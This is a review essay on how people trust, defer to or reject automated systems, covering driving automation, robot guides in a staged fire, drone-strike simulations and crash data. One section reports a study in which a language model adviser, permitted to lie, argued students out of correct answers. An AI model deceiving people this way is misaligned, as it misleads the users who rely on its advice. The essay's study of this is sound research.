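An American test-track experiment shows that the right and wrong cases can look similar to the driver. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), 36 people spent about two hours on public roads in a car that switched between manual driving, supervised automation and conditional automation. A researcher in the back seat secretly steered the car in its automated modes. Then, on a test track, a cardboard box appeared in the car's lane under conditional automation, and the car braked or swerved in time.

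Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened. This was appropriate reliance in the broad sense, since the car was responsible for driving and was avoiding the box. But participants knew that someone in the back seat had a second set of controls for emergencies, so some may have been trusting that person instead of the car.

Other drivers intervene when they shouldn't. *Do you trust me?* cites a 2022 simulator experiment by Becker and colleagues in which between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of drivers intervened while an automated car was braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in. Some of these interventions led to collisions. In a 2021 simulator experiment by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half the drivers intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state. Teaching drivers to step in at the first sign of trouble may therefore prevent some crashes and cause others.

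People in the American car could feel it begin to brake or swerve 78 metres from the box, nearly four seconds away. The Swedish drivers had to notice that their car was not responding. Stopping from 70 km/h as gently as the American car did takes about 64 metres, and the obstacle came back into view at 60 metres, so a car that was going to stop that gently would already have been braking. But a driver who waited a second to be sure would have used a third of the time available.

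### First impressions

Half an hour without a failure can create high trust. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) used ten short videos to create either high or low trust. They showed 42 students clips of a self-driving car meeting hazards such as a broken-down lorry. Half the students saw the car handle the hazard safely in all of the first ten clips, and the other half saw it fail every time.

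All the students then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, making it 95, 80 or 70 per cent accurate. They did the whole procedure three times, two days apart, once at each level of accuracy. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take control. After seeing what the car did, they said whether they wanted to change that decision, and in the last 20 videos they also rated their trust.

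The students' stated trust soon followed the car's actual accuracy, whichever ten videos they had seen first. Trust took about four videos to adjust after the failures and about two after the successes. However, students who had started with successes made decisions that agreed with the car's performance more often, and the car's accuracy in the later videos made no significant difference. According to the detailed results, students who had started with failures changed their decisions more often, although the abstract states the opposite.

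Ayoub and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, but their measure of agreement doesn't show whether students deferred to the car. It counts a choice as agreeing if the student left control to a car that then coped, or took over from one that then failed, so someone who always foresaw the outcome would score 100 per cent. The students who had begun with successes may have scored higher simply because they took over less often, which was usually the right choice in these videos. Students reconsidered only after seeing the outcome, so any change of decision reflected hindsight rather than a response to advice.

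It may also have been reasonable for the first ten videos to affect the students' decisions. By the end of a session at 95 per cent accuracy, one group had seen the car fail 11 times in 30 and the other only once, so even people who weighed every video equally would have treated the two cars differently. It is unclear why the trust ratings did not show the same lasting difference. Perhaps the students rated the video they had just watched but based their decisions on everything they had seen.

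First experience also seems to matter in a simulator. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people who got no takeover requests on their first drive did not lose trust when they got some on their second. Hergeth and colleagues found that the first takeover request sharply reduced trust, but that trust had risen again by the eighth. A test drive on an easy road may therefore have a lasting effect on how a new owner supervises the car.

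### Showing drivers when the car is unsure

One remedy is for the car to display its automation's uncertainty, so that drivers can prepare to act before the automation fails. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews several such displays. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw the uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner and trusted the automation less. In another experiment, however, a simple human-like symbol increased both drivers' trust and their awareness of the situation.

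Lower trust can be a good result when drivers trust a car too much. In that case, a display that makes them slightly more doubtful and quicker to take the wheel is working, even if they like the car less. A display that raises trust helps only if drivers trusted the car too little, or if their trust rises when the car's confidence is high and falls when it is low. Average trust over a whole drive isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

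Bars and symbols also don't show drivers what the car's uncertainty is about. Some designers have instead used augmented reality to mark objects on the driver's view of the road. The 2026 review describes one version that improved awareness without changing trust or mental effort. In another experiment, showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users made the display more demanding.

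An uncertainty display can't reveal a hazard that the system misses without registering any uncertainty. The Swedish test car was supposed to be unable to detect the stationary object, so a real car with the same limitation might have displayed full confidence until the collision.

### Graded warnings and attention reminders

Many cars give inattentive drivers increasingly strong reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that these reminders were very effective at changing drivers' behaviour. But the longer drivers used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after the alerts stopped. They had learned how much inattention the system allowed, which is different from learning when to intervene.

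The reminders can also come too late. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that one of the better systems, from Nissan, gave a sound and a visual alert about six seconds after the driver disengaged. It pulsed the brakes, a third kind of alert, only after about 21 seconds. Seven other systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert. At 70 km/h a car travels about 290 metres in 15 seconds, nearly five times the distance at which the Swedish drivers saw the obstacle reappear.

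Earlier and more frequent alerts would annoy drivers, who may then switch them off. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* recommends starting with an unobtrusive vibration and adding a sound only if the driver is repeatedly distracted or drowsy, or is clearly in danger. Separate IIHS research on lane departure warnings suggests that drivers find vibrations less annoying than sounds, so starting with a vibration could also make false alarms less disruptive. This would work only if drivers don't learn to ignore the vibration and wait for the sound.

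Making a warning more specific doesn't guarantee a faster response. Newman's *Building trust between driverless car and driver* describes a 2019 simulator experiment at the University of Michigan in which people did a visual search task while the car drove. Some heard only "stopped vehicle ahead". Others also heard whether they needed to take control. People said they trusted the system equally with either message, but they waited longer to take control after the fuller one. The researchers saw the delay as a sign of greater trust. People may also have waited because the fuller message took longer to hear, or because they expected an explicit instruction and stopped working out for themselves whether to act.

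Another approach is to keep drivers involved in the steering. Some cars let the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These owners were only describing what they would do, and holding the wheel did not help the Swedish drivers avoid an obstacle straight ahead. Holding the wheel may help more when the car drifts sideways. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them corrected the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning.

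## Experiments outside the car: emergencies, expertise and time pressure

In driving experiments, researchers seldom frighten people or record their judgement before giving them the machine's advice. Researchers in other settings have done one or the other. In some of their experiments, people gave up correct answers they had just recorded, which is stronger evidence of deference than the simulator studies provide. But most of these people had much longer to decide than a driver does.

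### A robot in a smoke-filled building

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led them to a conference room to fill in a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers had closed the conference room door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was directing them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

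Robinette, Li and colleagues report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although 13 of them had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. With so small a group, the true rate among people who have seen the robot fail could be as low as about 75 per cent, which would still be high.

However, the robot's advice during the fire was not clearly wrong. The smoke was in the hallway that led to the familiar door, so a back exit was a sensible suggestion, and a robot that can't find a meeting room may still give correct directions to an exit. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. These volunteers are the experiment's best evidence of deference, because they could see that the directions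 were wrong.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure that people were more willing to trust under time pressure. But everyone faced the same smoke and alarm, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the robot less if they had been calm or had more time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study.

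Robots don't always have this much influence in an evacuation. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions a 2015 experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which about 12 per cent of evacuees followed the robot. People often stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, so too little compliance can be as dangerous in a real fire as too much.

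### Reasons for complying other than trust

Robinette, Li and colleagues asked the volunteers afterwards whether following the robot showed that they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) object in *More Than Trust* that this question may have prompted people to say yes and hidden their other reasons for following the robot. They instead asked people whether they would comply with an unfamiliar robot, and why. In one study, 46 people watched videos of two robots, the box-shaped Turtlebot and TIAGo, which has a human-like upper body. In another, 50 people answered questions online. The table shows how many said they would comply.

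| The robot's request | Turtlebot, on video | TIAGo, on video | Online | Online, if a specialist had deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it to the assembly point during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Some people mentioned trust, but they also gave many other reasons. One said TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman. Another was ready to listen because the robot reminded them of the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars*. Several invented a role for the robot, such as checking that visitors were allowed in the building. In the fire scenario, a typical answer was "my only option is to follow".

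Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that complying is a sign of trust only if a person feels both at risk and free to refuse. During a fire in an unfamiliar building, people may feel they have no choice. By this standard, the request for ID is the best test of trust, and most people refused it.

This objection is a convincing criticism of treating compliance as trust, but the percentages are a poor guide to what people would do, because nobody had to leave a building or hand anything over. The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the request, since at least twice as many people agreed to unplug the cable after watching a video as did online. And compliance can be dangerous even without trust. Someone who follows a robot into a blocked room because they can't think of an alternative is in as much danger as someone who follows it out of trust.

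A driver at a complicated junction in an unfamiliar city may feel they have just as few options when the navigation system gives an instruction. If so, offering an alternative, such as a safe place to stop and look at the map, might reduce deference more than a warning not to trust the system.

### Giving up a first answer

The staged-fire experiment did not record where people would have gone without the robot, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's first judgements in a simulation of drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said how it had been marked and how confident they were, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again,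 and decided whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random, and nobody told them whether they had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

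UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 50, but those figures cover only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people almost always kept their first answer. Final accuracy across all trials was about 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online.

This experiment meets all three conditions for following a machine against one's own judgement, because participants gave an answer, heard the robot contradict it and then adopted the robot's answer. If first answers in the laboratory were as accurate when the robot disagreed as when it agreed, people gave up a little over half of their correct answers. They also seem to have switched without being fully persuaded, since those who switched in the laboratory rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 for their first answer and 48 for the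 new one.

But these were weak judgements about images people had seen only briefly, and those who were more confident were more likely to keep their answers. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer had started with a confidence of 66. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. If they had been right, switching would have been sensible. They were unlikely to discover their mistake, because even a robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with them about four times in 12, only two fewer than this one did.

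The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people switched 68 per cent of the time for a human-like robot and 65 per cent for a machine that only displayed text. People who thought the robot was more intelligent switched more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude from this that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, though they may also have had other motives to conform.

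People are more sceptical when they think a machine lacks the relevant ability. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that an AI adviser understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. Their written answers may not show how much the adviser influenced them. A driver could reasonably make a similar distinction, relying on an assistant's radar but not on its advice about whether to let another car in.

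In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot told a user to take medication at 4 pm, though the user remembered the time as 5 pm. When asked to imagine being the user, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. This is weaker evidence of deference than the drone experiment, because the participants were judging someone else's memory, not their own.

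### An adviser that is always wrong

People can also give up answers they are very sure of. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then reconsidered five of them with an AI adviser. In one of the four experiments, with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly, and confidence in those answers averaged 95 per cent. The adviser always backed the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with a language model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

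| The adviser's record on the four earlier questions | Discussion, students told the right answers | Discussion, students not told | One line, students told the right answers | One line, students not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who found out the right answer after each question learned to discount the bad adviser. Those who didn't find out were persuaded about as often by an adviser that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. The difference between the two rates, 48 and 38 per cent, could easily be chance. In the experiments with feedback, trust generally started high and fell after mistakes.

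The students who gave up their answer after a discussion were probably persuaded by the model's arguments, rather than following advice they still thought was wrong. The model had been told to argue as effectively as possible and was allowed to lie. The one-line advice gave no reasons, so students who switched after reading it must have either relied on its source or begun to doubt themselves. Up to a quarter of them abandoned a confident, correct answer this way. In-car warnings and turn instructions are more like the one-line advice than the discussion.

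In another of the experiments, the adviser was either a language model or another participant. The first time their adviser disagreed with them, people changed their answer 83 per cent of the time if the adviser was the model and 50 per cent if it was human. Nearly everyone who talked to the model realised it was an AI. But the model's messages were four times as long as the human advisers', so its advantage could be due to better arguments rather than any special respect for machines.

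Drivers get feedback on only some kinds of advice. Someone who turns into a closed road soon learns that the guidance was wrong, but someone who detours around a reported jam or brakes at a warning may never find out whether the advice was right. If the experimental results carry over to driving, drivers will learn to discount bad turn instructions much faster than bad detours or needless warnings.

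### Advice that breaks a rule

People who know a rule can form their own judgement before a machine gives them advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, taught 72 students to avoid collisions in a simulated ship by turning right, to pass behind the other ship. But in some situations a left turn was better. A decision aid recommended a direction, and the students had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. They knew that the aid took the rule into account and that it sometimes made mistakes. Its recommendations were correct on 28 of the 32 turns.

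When the aid's advice was correct, students followed it 82 per cent of the time if it recommended turning right, as the rule requires, and 61 per cent of the time if it recommended turning left. So knowing a rule made people less willing to follow advice that contradicted it. Because the advice was correct, this was under-reliance. Students who rejected correct advice to turn left passed an average of 43 pixels from the other ship on the screen, compared with 51 for those who accepted it.

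Pharmer and colleagues report that compliance on left turns rose from 48 per cent in an earlier experiment to 61 per cent, and they attribute the rise to their explanation of how the aid worked. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give the earlier figure as 63 per cent, which would mean that compliance did not rise.

The students followed the aid almost as often when it was wrong (68 per cent) as when it was right (72 per cent). In a second experiment, 56 other students did better, following 57 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 75 per cent of its correct ones. Showing some of them the aid's confidence level made no significant difference.

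Students followed the aid's advice on 81 per cent of easy problems but only 64 per cent of hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more when a problem was harder. The aid made no mistakes on the easy problems but was wrong on about 40 per cent of the hard ones, and students saw a score after every turn, so they could learn when to doubt it. In the drone simulation, where people got no feedback, those who were less certain deferred more. Difficulty may therefore make people defer more when they notice only their own uncertainty, but less when they can also see the aid make mistakes.

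The ship's rule resembles what an experienced driver knows about a familiar road, but the students had only just learned it. Drivers with years of practice might hold to their own rules more firmly. They might also recognise more quickly when a rule doesn't apply.

### Urging people to take risks or be careful

A robot can push people to take more risk without giving them any information. In *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2020), 180 students inflated balloons on a screen, earning a penny for each pump but losing a balloon's earnings if it burst. Some played alone, some beside a silent robot, and some beside a robot that asked questions such as "Why did you stop pumping?" Students the robot urged on pumped about 20% more than the others, while the silent robot had no effect.

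The robot's encouragement to take more risk was good advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any point up to 128 pumps, so someone who plans to stop after n pumps earns n(128 − n)/128 pence on average, which is highest at 64 pumps. The robot urged students on when they stopped before 50, and those who heard it earned about a fifth more than students playing alone.

Hanoch and colleagues also found that students playing alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not. They suggest that the encouragement overrode people's own experience. But each balloon burst at a random point, so one burst didn't help predict the next, and carrying on as before was the better response.

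The follow-up, *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025), had more worrying results. In it, 172 students played the same game alone, with an encouraging robot, or with one that made remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". This time encouragement made no difference, but the discouraging robot cut pumping by more than a third and reduced students' earnings. Gummerum and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment with on-screen characters in which only discouragement worked.

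Encouragement worked only in the first study, perhaps because that study paid students what they won, while the follow-up gave them tickets for a prize draw. Together, the experiments suggest that people accept advice to be careful more readily than advice to be bold. This fits Skitka's finding that students favoured whichever source indicated a need to stop. An assistant that wrongly tells drivers to slow down may therefore have more influence than one that wrongly tells them it is safe to overtake.

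### What a deadline changes

Time pressure should make even perfectly sensible people defer more to a machine. Suppose a person with plenty of time is right 90 per cent of the time on a choice between two options, and a machine is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the person will be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements and should usually stick to their own answer. If a deadline cuts the person's accuracy to 70 per cent, they will be right in only about 29 per cent of the disagreements. The best policy is then to follow the machine every time, although that means following its wrong advice too.

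In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller varied the deadline and reported that people relied more on an automated aid when they were short of time. Relying more on the aid helps if it is more accurate than a hurried person and does harm if it is less accurate. The increase is evidence of bias only if people defer more than their own loss of accuracy justifies.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time reduced accuracy as much as it did for people with no aid, but it did not reduce accuracy when the advice came after people had looked for themselves. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so even in a hurry they would have been more accurate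 if they had deferred to it more.

These accuracy figures don't show how often people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation, but they do suggest that it matters whether people look before they receive the recommendation. The aid gave no protection against time pressure when it came first, and a collision warning usually comes before a distracted driver has looked at the road. Delaying the warning until the driver has looked would defeat its purpose.

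### What higher stakes change

Higher stakes make deference more or less reasonable only if they change how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a crash and a needless stop both became a hundred times worse, the threshold for braking would stay the same, although checking would be more worthwhile if there were time. In the drone simulation, people were less likely to abandon a first answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", as we would expect if they thought killing civilians was the worse mistake.

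*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments with different stakes. People had to escape from a virtual building and could choose to use a robot guide. In one experiment, they could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, a countdown gave them 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. Everyone did two rounds, and the researchers tracked 90 people in each experiment who had chosen the robot in the first round.

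| | Bonus at stake | "Survival" at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first round | 90 of 106 (85%) | 90 of 129 (70%) |
| Chose it again after it had guided them well | 25 of 30 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Chose it again after it had guided them badly | 42 of 60 (70%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Fewer people chose the robot when their imagined survival depended on it, and many said they did not want to put their life in a machine's hands. They were also less forgiving of a failure, though that difference is close to what chance could produce. The emergency experiment also used a different robot, different wording and a stricter time limit, so these differences may not be due to the stakes alone. Participants also lost nothing by failing to survive the imagined emergency, while the supposedly lower stakes in the other experiment were real.

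People often followed the robot again for reasons other than trust. Of the 42 people in the bonus experiment who went back to a robot that had guided them badly, 20 did not say they trusted it, and many were simply curious.

Raising the stakes thus appears to reduce deference in the virtual building, whereas everyone in the smoke-filled building followed the robot. One possible reason is that the online participants knew that about half the people without a robot got out in time, so refusing it was a realistic option. They also made their choice on a screen before the round began, not in front of a robot with its arms pointing the way. If the difference in alternatives explains the results, danger makes people more selective about advice when they have a good alternative and more compliant when they don't. No experiment has yet tested this by varying the danger and the alternatives separately.

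Wagner argues that results from calm laboratories may not apply to real emergencies, because frightened people tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. That would explain how the volunteers behaved in the staged fire, but nobody measured how frightened they were.

### With seconds to act

These findings apply more directly to route guidance than to collision warnings. People in the drone simulation had unlimited time to study the image before giving their first answer. A driver approaching a junction also has time to form a view about the turn, hear the instruction and reconsider. But a driver with two seconds to respond to a collision warning may brake before forming any view, and a tendency to abandon first answers can't explain the braking in that case.

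The eight seconds in the ship experiment are closer to the time a driver might have after an early takeover request. But the students could pause the simulation before choosing and had nothing else to do. They also knew at the start of each problem that a decision was coming, whereas a driver may have gone months without a warning.

Time pressure can also have opposite effects depending on what the driver must do to overrule the machine. A driver can disobey a warning to brake by doing nothing, so one who brakes in a hurry has complied. But if the car steers itself towards an obstacle, the driver must take the wheel to overrule it, and a driver who is still undecided when time runs out has left the decision to the car. A shorter deadline could therefore make drivers seem to defer more to the automation without changing how much they trust it. Experiments in which people choose between two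 buttons don't capture this difference, because keeping an answer takes as much effort as changing it.

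## Drivers on real roads: recordings, switched-off systems and surveys

A driver who doubts an in-car system can take the wheel, ignore its advice or switch it off. Researchers have studied all three among people who used real systems for weeks or years. The studies record natural behaviour, but they rarely show whether the system was wrong or what the driver believed. Many of these drivers also chose their own cars, and people who pay for driving automation may trust it more than others would.

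### Eyes and hands over a month

A naturalistic study records people's everyday driving for days, months or years, without a strict experimental design. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) is a large example. Researchers from MIT and IIHS have since used this approach to study how drivers change over a month of using supervised automation.

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent a Volvo S90 to each of 29 drivers in the Boston area. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and controls its speed. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

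| Group | Distracted with no automation, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. Two weeks later, they were more than three times as distracted with it as at the start. We would expect this if trust grows while nothing goes wrong. But the later figures for these 20 people come from only 1.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, so a few long distractions could account for much of the increase.

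Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They had the newest software and drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups. Their training had also emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Drivers also used Pilot Assist less as the month went on, from 28 per cent of the recorded hours in the first two weeks to 16 per cent in the last two. Trust in the system therefore appears to have fallen if it is measured by use, but to have risen if it is measured by drivers' attention.

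In other recordings, drivers looked away for longer. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) cites a comparison of Tesla's Autopilot with manual driving, in which the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot. The proportion of glances lasting more than two seconds, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel 56 metres, was about five times as high.

Attention reminders change this behaviour, but not entirely as designers intend. In Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), 14 people who had never used supervised automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Autopilot detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, a tone usually followed. A driver who kept ignoring the alerts lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

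Between the first week and the last, silent reminders that did not escalate rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week and 43 per cent in the last. They had learned to respond before the tone sounded, and they then went back to what they had been doing.

Nudging the wheel counts as compliance, but it is weak evidence that drivers accepted the system's judgement. The sensor detects turning force, not touch, so about half the silent reminders appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Those drivers may have thought the reminder needless and nudged the wheel just to dismiss it. In 126 cases, drivers dismissed an alert with a knee or another part of the body. Drivers also varied widely, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked someone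 out.

### Taking over from the car

Drivers also overrule supervised automation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds involved car makers' own systems, and the rest involved openpilot, a separate driving system whose users contributed many of the recordings. The researchers excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and traffic lights, leaving 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle.

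In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted while the automation was still driving. The automation typically switched off only 0.08 seconds later, because braking commonly switches it off.

To study what prompts drivers to step in, Wang and Zhou also modelled how people brake just after taking over and compared this with how the automation had driven just before. Drivers were more likely to take over if their car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a human driver. With a gap of 30 metres, closing about 1 km/h faster than predicted raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 per cent. Drivers may therefore compare the car's braking with how they would brake themselves, although this measure only slightly improved predictions of when they would take over.

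The clearest disagreements between driver and system come from 749 safety-critical cases the researchers reviewed. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. A driver who sees such a vehicle and brakes is right to rely on what they see, because the system may not have registered it.

Danger often increased after drivers took over. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, the shortest time to a possible collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. This doesn't prove that the drivers had deferred to the system for too long, because even prompt braking takes time to slow a car.

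These recordings can't show how often drivers fail to overrule a car when they should. For comparison, Wang and Zhou used stretches in which the automation stayed on as the car closed on another vehicle. A driver who did nothing during those stretches may have been confident, worried or looking at a phone.

### Warnings that owners switch off

Switching off a warning system is a stronger rejection than ignoring one alarm, because the driver also loses the correct warnings. Automotive Fleet's *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016) reported an IIHS check of 184 Hondas at two dealerships in Virginia. Only one had its collision warning switched off, but two thirds had their lane departure warning off.

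How often the warnings sound probably explains much of this difference. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, note that lane warnings sound much more often in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without signalling. Such a warning is correct, since the car is leaving its lane, but it is no use to a driver who meant to change lanes. Owners who switch the system off may therefore believe its warnings but find them annoying.

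Cox and colleagues checked 2,384 cars at dealerships around Washington in 2023 and found that owners had left the lane system on in 87 per cent of them, compared with 51 per cent in a 2016 study. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93 per cent of the 293 cars for which they recorded that setting.

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* mostly credits car makers for making lane systems less annoying. Many newer systems steer the car back into its lane instead of only warning the driver, and owners were more likely to leave these on. But owners were also more likely to leave a system on if they had to go through a menu to switch it off instead of pressing a button. Some of these owners may have put up with the system or never found the setting.

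Audible speed warnings are much less popular. Only 14 per cent of cars with an audible warning had it on, while 70 per cent of cars with speed warnings had at least the visual warning on. But Cox and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more than 60 per cent of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible warning on. The survey covered different drivers, and some owners may never have changed the original settings, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on predictions based on what drivers say they would accept.

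### Speed-limit assistance in Europe

All newly registered cars in the European Union have had to include speed-limit assistance since 7 July 2024, according to a minister's answer to the Austrian Parliament (2026). The system identifies the limit from road signs, map data or both, and warns drivers who exceed it. It must switch back on whenever the car starts, so drivers who dislike it have to turn it off on every trip.

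Privacy rules may be one reason most figures come from surveys and not from the cars themselves. A 2021 document from the Council of the EU restricts what speed-limit systems may record, keep or transmit about individual speeding incidents. The restriction makes it harder to measure how often drivers override correct warnings and how often they override wrong ones.

Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,584 UK car owners for the consumer organisation Which?. Speed assistance was the feature drivers most often turned off, with 46 per cent doing so at least some of the time. The figures were 42 per cent for lane keeping and 34 per cent for automatic emergency braking.

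The British survey and the American dealership checks measured different things, so the survey's figure for emergency braking can be consistent with the 93 per cent of American cars that had it on. A driver who switches a system off on one trip in 20 would count as switching it off in the survey, but a dealership check would probably find it on.

Drivers have good reason to doubt some speed warnings. Passingham describes systems that mistake an unofficial 5 mph sign for 50 mph, or read the "3 t" on a weight-limit sign as a speed limit of 30. One owner's car gave the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, also found in road tests that systems misread limits. A driver who sees the correct sign and ignores the warning is right to rely on their own judgement.

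Drivers also switch off speed assistance for reasons other than distrust. According to Which?, most people who switched it off felt they didn't need it. A driver who intends to speed may find a correct warning as irritating as a wrong one. Complaints about lane keeping were stronger, and half of those who turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

A larger European survey of almost 13,500 responses, commissioned by the motoring federation FIA, suggests a closer link between trust and switching systems off. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports an average trust score of 3.76 for adaptive cruise control, which 12.8 per cent of drivers switched off, and 2.80 for lane keeping, which 30.7 per cent switched off. MdynamiX found lane keeping especially unsatisfactory on country roads and in bad weather,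 where the company expected the greatest safety gains. If the system performs badly there, low trust may be well calibrated.

Professional drivers also switch lane keeping off. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of more than 500 truck drivers did so.

European law requires the European Commission to assess how accurate speed assistance is in real driving (*Article 14 Review and reporting*, 2020). The Commission plans to evaluate the wider safety regulation in 2027, according to ETSC (2026). If that evaluation separately measures how drivers respond to correct and incorrect warnings, it could show whether they reject the system too often.

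### Effects on crashes

Crash records give a rough idea of how much protection drivers lose by rejecting these systems. Cox and colleagues report that collision warnings combined with automatic emergency braking reduce front-to-rear crashes by up to half. Lane departure warnings reduce the crashes they target by only 3 to 11 per cent. Slides from NAIC, the US association of insurance regulators, put the reduction at 14 per cent for blind spot warnings.

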